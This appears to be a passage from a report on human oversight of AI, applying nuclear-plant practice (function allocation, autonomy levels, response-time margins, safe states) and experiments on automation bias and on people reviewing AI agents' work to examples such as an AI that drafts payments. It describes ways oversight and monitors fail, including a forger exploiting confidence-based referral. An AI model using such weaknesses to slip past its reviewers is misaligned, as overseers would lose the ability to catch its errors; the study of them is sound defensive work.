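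The most relevant distinction for approval is between the two regions where a failure could seriously affect safety. In region three, people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it, as when an AI helps to design a safety system. The checking has to be robust because the danger is an unnoticed error. In region four, people might be able to verify the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Either the AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the damage. The three regulators do not suggest a hurried human check as a substitute.

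AI uses that look low-stakes can also create risks. The regulators imagine an AI that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then has more needless shutdowns, each of which can trigger a reactor shutdown, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should. An engineer asked to approve each maintenance change separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

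The regulators accept that designers may allocate functions to AI by comparing its strengths and weaknesses with people's. They add that every function given to a machine creates monitoring work for a person, and that this matters more with AI because nobody has a reliable way to identify its faults. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions. They have much less basis for judging whether an AI is working correctly, and if it usually works well they may stop checking it and no longer be an effective backup.

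Adelard goes into more detail and proposes four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the AI may do | An example from the payments office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Supply facts that a person interprets | Find earlier invoices from the same supplier |
| Advice | Suggest an action that a person must accept | Draft a payment for the clerk to release |
| Limited control | Take simple actions within set limits, which a person can veto | Pay known suppliers up to $500 |
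| Full autonomy | Plan complex actions across several systems with little oversight | Keep suppliers paid, using the mailbox, the database and the bank |

Under limited control, engineers can list most of the ways the AI might fail, such as paying too much or too little. Under full autonomy, Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every sequence of actions the system might take, let alone which ones are safe. A monitor could then react only once the system had reached an unsafe state. In practice, Adelard would confine such systems to uses with no safety significance, or to settings where something external limits what they can do, such as an enclosed space for a robot.

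In Adelard's scheme, the amount of human oversight a system needs depends on how critical the function is, how autonomous the AI is and how well the interface lets people understand it. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. For more critical uses, it suggests a "human in command", where the AI performs only specified tasks and only on request. Adelard attributes these categories to the EU's AI Act, although Article 14 does not use them.

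Adelard also explains why its preferred arrangement may fail. Operators need time, experience and knowledge to spot wrong information, but companies may adopt AI to work faster or to employ less skilled, cheaper staff. If the business case depends on quick approvals by junior clerks, those clerks will lack the time and skill that the safety case requires.

A conventional program can sometimes check the AI's work. For example, an AI might propose a plan that engineers test on a simulation of the plant before anyone carries it out. The AI can be wrong most of the time, provided that the simulation reliably rejects bad plans. For payments, a simple program could compare the account number on each draft with a list of numbers that suppliers confirmed by telephone. This would stop one common kind of fraud more dependably than a tired clerk would, but it would not detect an invoice for goods that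 never arrived.

Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, is confident that people will keep a role in safety-related operations, because designers' assumptions will sometimes fail. But Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight, and argues that designers who intend to rely on the human role must plan it from the first day. Bye also suggests what the paper calls a wild idea, a system that mixes bad advice with good so that operators have to stay alert. US airports already do something milder, according to the NRC review. They mix training trials into baggage screeners' real work so that the screeners stay able to spot very rare items. A payments office could similarly plant forged invoices among the real ones, which could help keep the clerk alert and would show how many forgeries the clerk catches.

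### The US rule for advanced reactors

The NRC has meanwhile widened function allocation itself through its new licensing rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually known as Part 53. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) describes it as an optional route meant to make licensing faster and cheaper while still putting safety first.

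The Code of Federal Regulations section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to show how they assign each safety function to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent safety characteristics. A pump that needs power is an active feature. Cooling water that circulates because hot water rises is a passive feature, and a reactor whose chain reaction slows as it heats up has an inherent safety characteristic. The Code defines automation as any device or system that wholly or partly accomplishes a function or task, which is broad enough to include AI.

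These extra options let designers ask how far safety depends on people. A 2025 conference paper cited in the NRC review goes further and proposes that designers test how well a plant copes when people perform badly. The same question is useful for AI. If a company gives its AI a bank account that holds $5,000 and cannot be overdrawn, the company cannot lose more than $5,000 on a single payment, even if the clerk is careless or absent. The company could also have the bank hold payments to new accounts for a day. Such limits suit losses that a company can cap or reverse, but they help much less when an AI wrongly refuses somebody a loan or sends confidential records to a stranger.

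Part 53 still requires human operators. Licensed operators at every plant must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed, even at "self-reliant" plants, whose designs do not depend on operators to limit the harm from an accident. Those plants must also have enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continually and to provide "continuity of responsibility" at all times. The NRC requires operators at these plants partly so that somebody is always responsible, which is a different reason from expecting them to outperform the machine.

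### Reasons for a human that do not depend on performance

Even if a bank's AI judged loan applications more accurately than any loan officer, there would still be arguments for involving a person. Somebody should be accountable for a refusal. An applicant may feel that dignity requires a person to consider something this serious. An applicant who thinks the decision is wrong should also be able to contest it before someone with the power to change it, even though a more accurate AI would lead to fewer disputes.

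The NRC review cannot help weigh arguments about dignity or rights. Dickerson excluded papers mainly about the ethical or legal implications of AI and automation, along with the search terms "legal" and "ethics". That was sensible for a review meant to update reactor guidance, but it means that agreement among the review's sources that people should decide should not count as evidence on those arguments.

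The decision matrix also leaves out these reasons, because both its axes measure performance. The 1983 panel considers the welfare of the people who run the plant but has no step for considering the people a decision affects, because control functions in a power station do not involve judging individuals. The method can therefore reflect accountability, dignity and the right to contest a decision only through mandatory allocations, when a law or policy already requires a person.

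This is crude, because the panel cannot trade some accuracy for more dignity. But it leaves the choice with legislators and senior managers, who have a better claim than engineers to decide what people are owed. It also leads to the method's next question, whether the person can do the job, and the answer depends on why the rule requires a person.

| Reason for a person | What that person must be able to do | When |
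| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Understand how the system works and change or stop its use | Before it goes into service and throughout its use |
| Dignity | Give the individual's case real consideration | Before the decision takes effect |
| Right to contest | Hear the objection and reverse the decision | After the decision |

Dignity is the only reason that clearly supports requiring approval in advance. A bank that wants customers to be able to contest refusals would do better to pay for a good appeals team than to have an officer click through every refusal first. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions work roughly this way. If a rule requires approval without giving a reason, nobody can tell whether a four-minute review is enough.

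### The overseer who takes the blame

Requiring a person for the sake of accountability can leave that person blamed for failures they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), whose cases include Three Mile Island. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure and protect the system's reputation.

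Suppose a clerk approves two hundred payment drafts in a morning, and one of them sends $80,000 to a fraudster. The log records the clerk's name and the time of the click, so it looks as if a human reviewed the payment and made a mistake. The log does not record that the AI had marked the supplier as verified, or that the office allowed about a minute for each payment.

Adelard suggests separating role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. In this case, the AI's error was one cause of the loss, and checking drafts was part of the clerk's role. The company may be legally liable to its supplier, and much of the moral responsibility may belong to the manager who set the pace. The Canadian, British and American regulators also warn that once a machine makes decisions, a person may or may not be responsible for what it does. A company should decide who is responsible for what before anything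 goes wrong, because afterwards everyone else involved has a reason to blame the clerk.

The nuclear method's requirement for evidence gives the clerk some protection, because if the company never showed that the clerk could catch forgeries, the fault lies in the allocation. But the company's lawyers could use the written record against the clerk if it assigns the clerk "detection of fraudulent invoices" without any trials to support the assignment. The record should therefore also name whoever set the clerk's workload and include evidence that the clerk could manage it.

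## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

The 1983 procedure includes a test of whether a person can do the job. To pass it, someone who approves an AI's proposals has to stop the wrong ones without blocking too many of the right ones. The best evidence on whether people can do this comes from experiments in which researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong and count how many errors people catch.

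### Detection and false rejection

An approver's detection rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the approver rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of its correct outputs that the approver rejects. A panel needs both numbers, because a clerk who rejects every payment has a detection rate of 100% and a clerk who approves every payment has a false rejection rate of zero.

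Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 payments and 20 are wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of wrong payments and rejects 5% of correct ones would reject 12 wrong payments, let 8 through and reject 49 correct ones, so about four in five rejected payments would be correct. If a better AI got only 2 in 1,000 wrong and the clerk's rates stayed the same, the clerk would reject about 40 correct payments for every wrong one, and most clerks would probably start to reject fewer payments.

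The gap between the two rates shows whether the clerk can tell good drafts from bad. A clerk who rejects 30% of the wrong drafts and 30% of the correct ones does no better than someone who rejects drafts at random.

Many experiments report only overall accuracy or how often people follow the machine. People can have high overall accuracy while catching few of the machine's errors, because anyone who always agrees with a machine that is usually right will usually be right too.

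### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

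The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Missing an event because the aid was silent counted as an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted counted as an error of commission.

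| Events | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 3.92 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| The other 88 | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Students with the aid rejected only about 35% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They rarely rejected correct instructions, since they responded correctly to 94% of the events that the aid handled properly.

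The aid therefore improved the students' overall results, but the students were poor at catching its mistakes. Such an aid is worth buying for a company that cares only about the average, but the 35% is the relevant figure for one whose safety case relies on a person to catch the aid's wrong instructions.

A clerk who approves a forged invoice that the AI has drafted for payment makes an error of commission. A clerk who fails to notice that the AI has overlooked an invoice makes an error of omission. Prior approval gives the clerk a chance to prevent only the first kind, because an overlooked invoice produces no draft to reject, and somebody would have to check the mailbox separately to find it.

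### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The students had either an aid or none, but designers usually choose among several degrees of automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this choice. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but performed worse when it failed. They also had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system was doing. The group calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

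The meta-analysis ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment and correlated the ranks with performance. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a failure. In experiments where the degrees ranged from analysing information to choosing an action, the correlation after a failure was −0.90, though few of these experiments measured performance after a failure. An AI that drafts payments for approval has already chosen an action, so it is the riskier kind of automation.

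These correlations do not measure detection rates or the size of the loss. In this part of the meta-analysis, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. A clerk would almost certainly notice that an AI had stopped working, but could easily overlook one wrong account number.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the effect occurs in complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. None of the results they list for those four shows the predicted loss of performance or awareness.

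Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, varied how much a computerised procedure system helped licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 slide presentation by the same researchers, reports similar results from other simulator studies. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. Plant experts identified 17 occasions when the operators had probably lost track of what was happening. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these occasions and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and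 did not affect how people handled failures, but most of the participants were engineers working alone.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment with licensed crews did not properly test the effect, for several reasons:

- A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system itself kept working. Help from a system that works could easily improve a crew's response to a fault.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
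- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.
- With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, because they reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning defend their awareness test by saying that it had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That does not answer the objection about the valve, which matters most for approval rules. A panel needs to know whether a crew would notice if the procedure system's instructions gave the wrong valve to open. The experiment did not include such an error, so it cannot show that licensed operators catch a machine's mistakes. It does give designers a good reason to test their own trained staff rather than rely on results from students.

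Expertise may not be enough, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and beginners become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice did not overcome this.

### When the person is better than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The AI systems are now outdated, and AI is probably now better at many of the tasks that people did better then, but the comparison between stronger and weaker partners is still useful.

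The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Effect of combining people and AI |
| --- | --- |
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| With people alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| With the AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

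AI input usually helped people, but when the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person usually made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which the AI alone was right about fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and the two together 90%.

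In every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In every 100 bird pictures, they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. The AI was wrong about 27 of those pictures, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, a detection rate of at least 63%.

This is a problem if approval is meant to improve accuracy. An approver helps most when people are better than the AI at the task, but the 1983 decision matrix would often give such tasks to a person anyway. Where the AI is better, the approver may reduce accuracy. The approver could still be worth having if the few errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce. For example, a clerk who delays ten genuine payments but stops one $80,000 forgery has probably helped the company, even though those decisions would lower a simple accuracy score.

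The results varied widely between experiments. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although designers often provide both to help people oversee the AI.

### People who reject good and bad advice alike

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then received advice, some of it wrong, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst. These participants could then change their answer.

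Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI may make people readier to defer to it. These rates show how much the advice influenced people, but not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught, because some of the advice was correct and changing an answer was not necessarily an error. The 23% also includes cases in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so people had no reason to change it.

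The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment much closer to the work the AI Act regulates. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

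The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians, while the fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often ignored both AIs. Even when an AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

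The more important result for an approval rule is that people did not override the discriminatory system more often than the fair one. Overrides were common, so an auditor who only counted them might have wrongly concluded that oversight was working. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

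The applicants were volunteers whose job was adding up numbers and whose loan was part of a game about trust, so the result may not carry over exactly to a bank. But the overseers were professionals, and they had a warning that few loan officers receive. In interviews afterwards, some overseers said they needed clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

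### Reviewing the work of AI agents

The systems in those experiments mostly gave one answer at a time. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people check the longer work of AI agents.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that answers questions by operating a computer. When people saw the usual long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, they missed small errors with important effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the new interface by its staff's opinions would probably have adopted it as a safety improvement.

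In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an agent that wrote code. Some tasks contained silent defects, which running the supplied example might not reveal. Participants resolved these defects in 10 of 36 cases (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

To resolve a defect, a participant had to suspect a problem, run a test that exposed it, understand the result and get the code fixed. People failed at different points, and some saw evidence of the defect but did not resolve it, so the resolution rate may be lower than the rate at which people noticed something wrong. Resolution is the more useful measure for a company that relies on the reviewer, because a defect stays in the code if the reviewer notices it but accepts the code anyway.

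*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study of 36 people. It says that participants were confident while missing defects because they made generic checks, such as rerunning an example, instead of using a test designed to expose the particular fault. In the payments office, a clerk could make the same mistake by asking the AI whether the invoice is genuine. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would be a better test, because a forger cannot change the answer by writing a more convincing invoice.

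*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and need to supervise it while it works. The coding experiment supports the first claim. But the earlier study of agents found that showing people an agent's steps did not solve the problem either, so a rule that only gives the approver more to read may achieve little.

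### What improves detection

Teaching people about the errors they are likely to make has helped in at least one experiment. Skitka put another 144 students through a version of the flight task, some alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second learned that they must check them, and a third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

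| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Taught about both kinds of error | 2.59 | 57% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Just telling people to check made no statistically significant difference. The results give some support for the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but even the best group followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training had no effect on errors of omission, and the students did the task soon after it, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last a year.

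Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help. Adding a second student did not help either, even though both students were responsible for watching the instruments, so two people are not automatically a better safeguard than one. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve and sat at the same display, so the experiment did not test the separate verification that the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification.

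Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is sensible, since they cannot copy an answer they have not seen. However, none of these experiments measured how much it helps. All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants decided first, so there was no comparison group that saw the advice first. The method also takes time, because a clerk who works out every payment before opening the AI's draft does as much work as before the company bought the AI. The company could use the method only for large payments or for a random sample.

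The experiments give only indirect support for planting errors in people's work, as airports do with training items for baggage screeners. In the first flight experiment, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of omission (correlation −0.35) and commission (−0.44). Planted errors might therefore help by making people expect mistakes, but careful students may simply have noticed more of the aid's mistakes. Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how many errors people catch. If a clerk catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the company can estimate a detection rate of 90%, with a confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

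Reviewing fewer cases may help because attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five of a coding agent's actions to review each day with one that sends five hundred. It argues that tired reviewers start to approve everything, and shows that safety can be highest when the system refers only some of the risky actions. The best number of referrals depends on how quickly reviewers tire, so a company cannot take it from somebody else's model.

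It also matters which cases people are asked to decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with an AI's help. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

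*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison that shows how much choosing the right cases for human review can reduce the amount of review needed. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but reaching the same 76% reliability target required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

In the payments office, the AI would pay the invoices it was confident about and pass the rest to the clerk. A forger could exploit this by making an invoice that the AI is confident about. A fact-checking experiment is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because nobody in it is trying to fool the AI. The clerk should therefore also see a random sample of the confident cases, and a fixed rule should send certain payments, such as any to a new account, to the clerk regardless of the AI's confidence.

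### Rare errors, long shifts and better machines

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. One reason is that a study needs enough errors to measure how often people catch them. In the first flight experiment, the aid failed on 12 events out of 100. If one payment draft in 500 is wrong, a clerk who reviews 100 a day will see a wrong one about once a week. The company would need 25,000 drafts, about a year of this clerk's work, to observe 50 real errors. The clerk's detection rate could well be lower than in an experiment, because after several days of correct drafts the clerk expects the next one to be correct too.

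The students also spent little more than an hour on the experimental trials. A clerk works all day, answers the telephone, and has a manager who notices when payments are late. Real stakes may make the clerk more careful than students working for course credit or the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who earned about €4 to €6 on average. But the pressure to finish could just as easily make the clerk less careful. Only a trial in the office, at the normal pace and both early and late in the day, could show which effect is stronger.

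Experiments are harder to run when the AI outperforms its reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people are then poor at deciding when to overrule it, but experimenters could measure this only because they already knew the right answers. If an AI writes a proof or a program that nobody in the office fully understands, a tester may be unable to tell whether a reviewer's objection is correct. Planting errors may not help either, because the tester can plant only errors that a person can think of, and the AI's own errors may be of a different kind.

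A company can get around part of this problem by testing reviewers on old cases whose outcomes are now known. For payments, it could use drafts from two years ago that suppliers have since confirmed or disputed. This is harder for a bank, which eventually learns which approved borrowers failed to repay but rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It is therefore much easier to measure how well loan officers catch the AI's wrong approvals than how well they catch its wrong refusals, which are the errors that human review is supposed to protect applicants from.

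## Response times and machine speed

In most experiments on catching machine errors, the researchers decided how long people had, but at work the time available depends on how quickly a mistake does harm. Nuclear regulators have long had to decide how many minutes an operator needs, and what the design must do when there is less time.

The NRC's *Item B-17*, a file on one of the agency's safety issues, dates the American search for a time criterion to 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Plants then relied on operators to respond to certain faults. After a pipe break, for example, crews at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling to a different mode by hand, and how long they had depended on the size of the break.

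### The 30-minute rule

Britain's nuclear safety principle ESS.8 calls for safety systems to start automatically in all fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes, and then to work without human action. A companion principle, ESS.9, covers faults in which people have to act later. The company must show that the safety system can run unaided for long enough before they act, normally about half an hour. A cooling system that needs somebody to refill its tank after ten minutes would fail this test.

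The 30-minute figure is a design principle based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR states that the figure does not come from an analysis of how long operators need, which would vary with the event and the plant.

The half hour starts when the control room receives a signal that the safety system is needed. The association of Western European regulators starts it at the fault, so a late alarm leaves the operators less time. IAEA guidance suggests 60 minutes for tasks out in the plant, since somebody may have to walk there.

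ONR accepts shorter times for some jobs, such as crane driving. A crane driver already has the controls in hand, can face only a few kinds of fault, recognises them easily and always responds by stopping the crane. Owners of existing plants can also argue case by case for earlier human action, if they show why automation is not reasonably practicable.

People who write rules for AI should therefore not copy the number. A clerk can compare two account numbers in a few seconds, while a loan officer might need more than half an hour to understand a company's financial statements. The requirement to design for the period when nobody is ready to act does carry over.

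### How the US standard adds up the minutes

The American approach is to calculate a time for each kind of event. *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) sets out how to decide whether operators may perform a safety action or the plant must do it automatically. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) published the current edition in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2024.

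*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures from the 1994 edition. The diagnosis time runs from the alarm to the crew's choice of a procedure. The action time is a fixed allowance plus one minute for each manipulation, such as opening a valve.

| How often the event is expected at one reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
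| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute + 1 per manipulation | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes + 1 per manipulation | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 minutes + 1 per manipulation | 26 minutes |

Crews get more time for rare events, which makes sense because they have seen such events only in training. The standard's times are based on simulator measurements and should cover about 95% of responses. According to GlobalSpec's summary of an earlier edition, these are the minimum times a design must allow before its safety analysis can count on an operator. They are not predictions of how long a real crew will take.

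The totals depend heavily on how engineers classify an event. Lee and colleagues, who work for a reactor engineering company, give the example of a break in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. Korean plants put this event in the most frequent class, which would give a minimum of 7 minutes. The American plant on which they were modelled put it in the middle class, which would give 14 minutes. In practice, the Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes, and the American analysis assumed 10. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too cautious for the more frequent events, but want the shorter times verified before operating plants adopt them.

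The NRC (2016) warns in its human factors review plan that the standard's intervals come from tests with analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. That is also a good reason not to use them for AI, because reading a model's explanation of a payment is a different task from reading a dial.

### Time margin

Engineers find out whether an operator can act soon enough by calculating the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required:

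**time margin = (time window − signal delay) − (detection + diagnosis + decision + action)**

The time window runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when acting would still prevent the harm. The signal delay is the part of that window before anyone could notice the fault. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses similar terms for fires at nuclear plants.

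Suppose a reactor crew must start a pump within 50 minutes of an alarm. The crew needs 20 minutes to understand the problem and 8 to start the pump, so it would finish after 28 minutes, with 22 to spare. However, ONR would not normally accept a safety case that relies on any action in the first 30 minutes. If the crew begins the 8-minute task at minute 30, it finishes at minute 38, and the margin falls to 12 minutes.

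The NRC suggests, as one method, that the margin equal the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error. If the crew might start the wrong pump and need 15 minutes to correct the mistake, a margin of 12 minutes is too small. NRC staff look more closely at complex situations and at margins under 30 minutes.

The company must then time its operating crews in a realistic simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If the crews fail, the company must change the design. If no manual method works, it should consider automation. Even after the crews pass, the company must keep monitoring whether its operators can still perform the action.

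The same calculation works for payments. Suppose the bank releases each payment an hour after the AI submits it, and the payment appears on the clerk's list after five minutes. The clerk then has 55 minutes to stop it. The clerk checks the list every 10 minutes, needs up to 12 minutes to phone the supplier and takes 3 minutes to decide and cancel. The margin is 30 minutes, enough to try the supplier again if nobody answers. If the company switches to instant payments that arrive in 10 seconds, the margin falls to about minus 25 minutes, and training the clerk cannot make it positive.

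### Error probabilities for diagnosis

People can fail to reach the right diagnosis even with a positive margin. In their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC, Swain and Guttmann estimated how often this would happen. The basic figures apply to a control room crew facing a single abnormal event.

| Time since the alarm | Probability that the crew has not diagnosed the event correctly |
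| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The numbers are round because they came mainly from expert judgment, as few measurements existed of how crews diagnose accidents. The handbook gives wide ranges, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 at 30 minutes. According to a presentation by the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, the handbook describes this relationship between time and reliability as "wildly speculative".

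Engineers kept using the handbook anyway. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), still gave students its tables. Another NRC report based its curves for diagnosis time on simulator data from accident scenarios, which is a better basis than judgment. But the agency still relies on judgment, and has since funded a study that asked experts how to estimate the chance that an operator needs more time than is available.

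The handbook's figures describe trained crews who know from an alarm that something is wrong. A loan officer usually gets no alarm and would have to notice the problem in a file that looks normal, so a bank should not quote the handbook to show that an officer with 20 minutes will miss only one error in 100. The general shape of the curve is more believable than its numbers. It shows that the first few minutes matter most and that someone with only seconds will often get a difficult case wrong.

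### Holding an action or setting limits beforehand

If harm occurs before a person can diagnose the problem, human approval cannot prevent it. Designers can make the machine wait, or they can let it act within limits that people set beforehand.

Waiting works when the harm would come from the AI's own action and a delay matters little. A supplier can usually wait until the afternoon, so the AI can draft the payment and hold it until the clerk has phoned. The clerk then only has to finish checking before the invoice is due. This is prior approval only if the payment stays on hold when nobody answers. If the software sends it after ten minutes without an answer, the clerk is only on the loop.

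Waiting for human approval doesn't work when the harm comes from something other than the AI's own actions. Suppose a bank's AI notices that a thief is using a stolen card every few seconds. If the AI waits for an employee to approve a block, the thief keeps spending. The bank should let the AI block the card at once and have people decide in advance how many cards it may block in an hour and how long each block may last. The US exemption for weapons that defend against time-critical attacks follows similar reasoning.

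The bank could also split the function, as the 1983 procedure recommends. The AI would freeze the card immediately, because an employee can easily reverse a freeze, but the AI would need approval to close the customer's account.

This design would not satisfy a law that requires prior approval of every action. The bank would also need evidence that its limits work, for instance from running the AI on last year's card transactions and counting how many honest customers it would have cut off.

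### Why a reactor can act without asking

A reactor's protection system can act alone largely because shutdown is usually the safe state. An unnecessary shutdown reduces electricity production and puts some strain on the plant, but missing a necessary one is normally much worse, so designers can make the system quick to act.

Even a shut-down reactor is safe only while its cooling works, because its fuel keeps producing heat, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed. The automatic systems therefore have to shut the reactor down and keep it cooled.

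Many AI actions have no equivalent to a reactor's safe shutdown, so somebody has to examine the consequences of stopping them. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and someone stops it halfway, some records may exist in both places and others in neither. If it has sent half of a company's job offers, stopping will not withdraw those offers. A hospital system that stops ordering drugs may harm patients just as one that orders the wrong drugs would.

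Designers can sometimes create a safe state. For example, the agent could copy every record to the new database, check the copies and delete the originals only after a person approves. Anybody could then stop it before the deletion without losing data, because the originals would still exist. This takes extra storage and time.

### Patriot, Knight Capital and AI-run hacking

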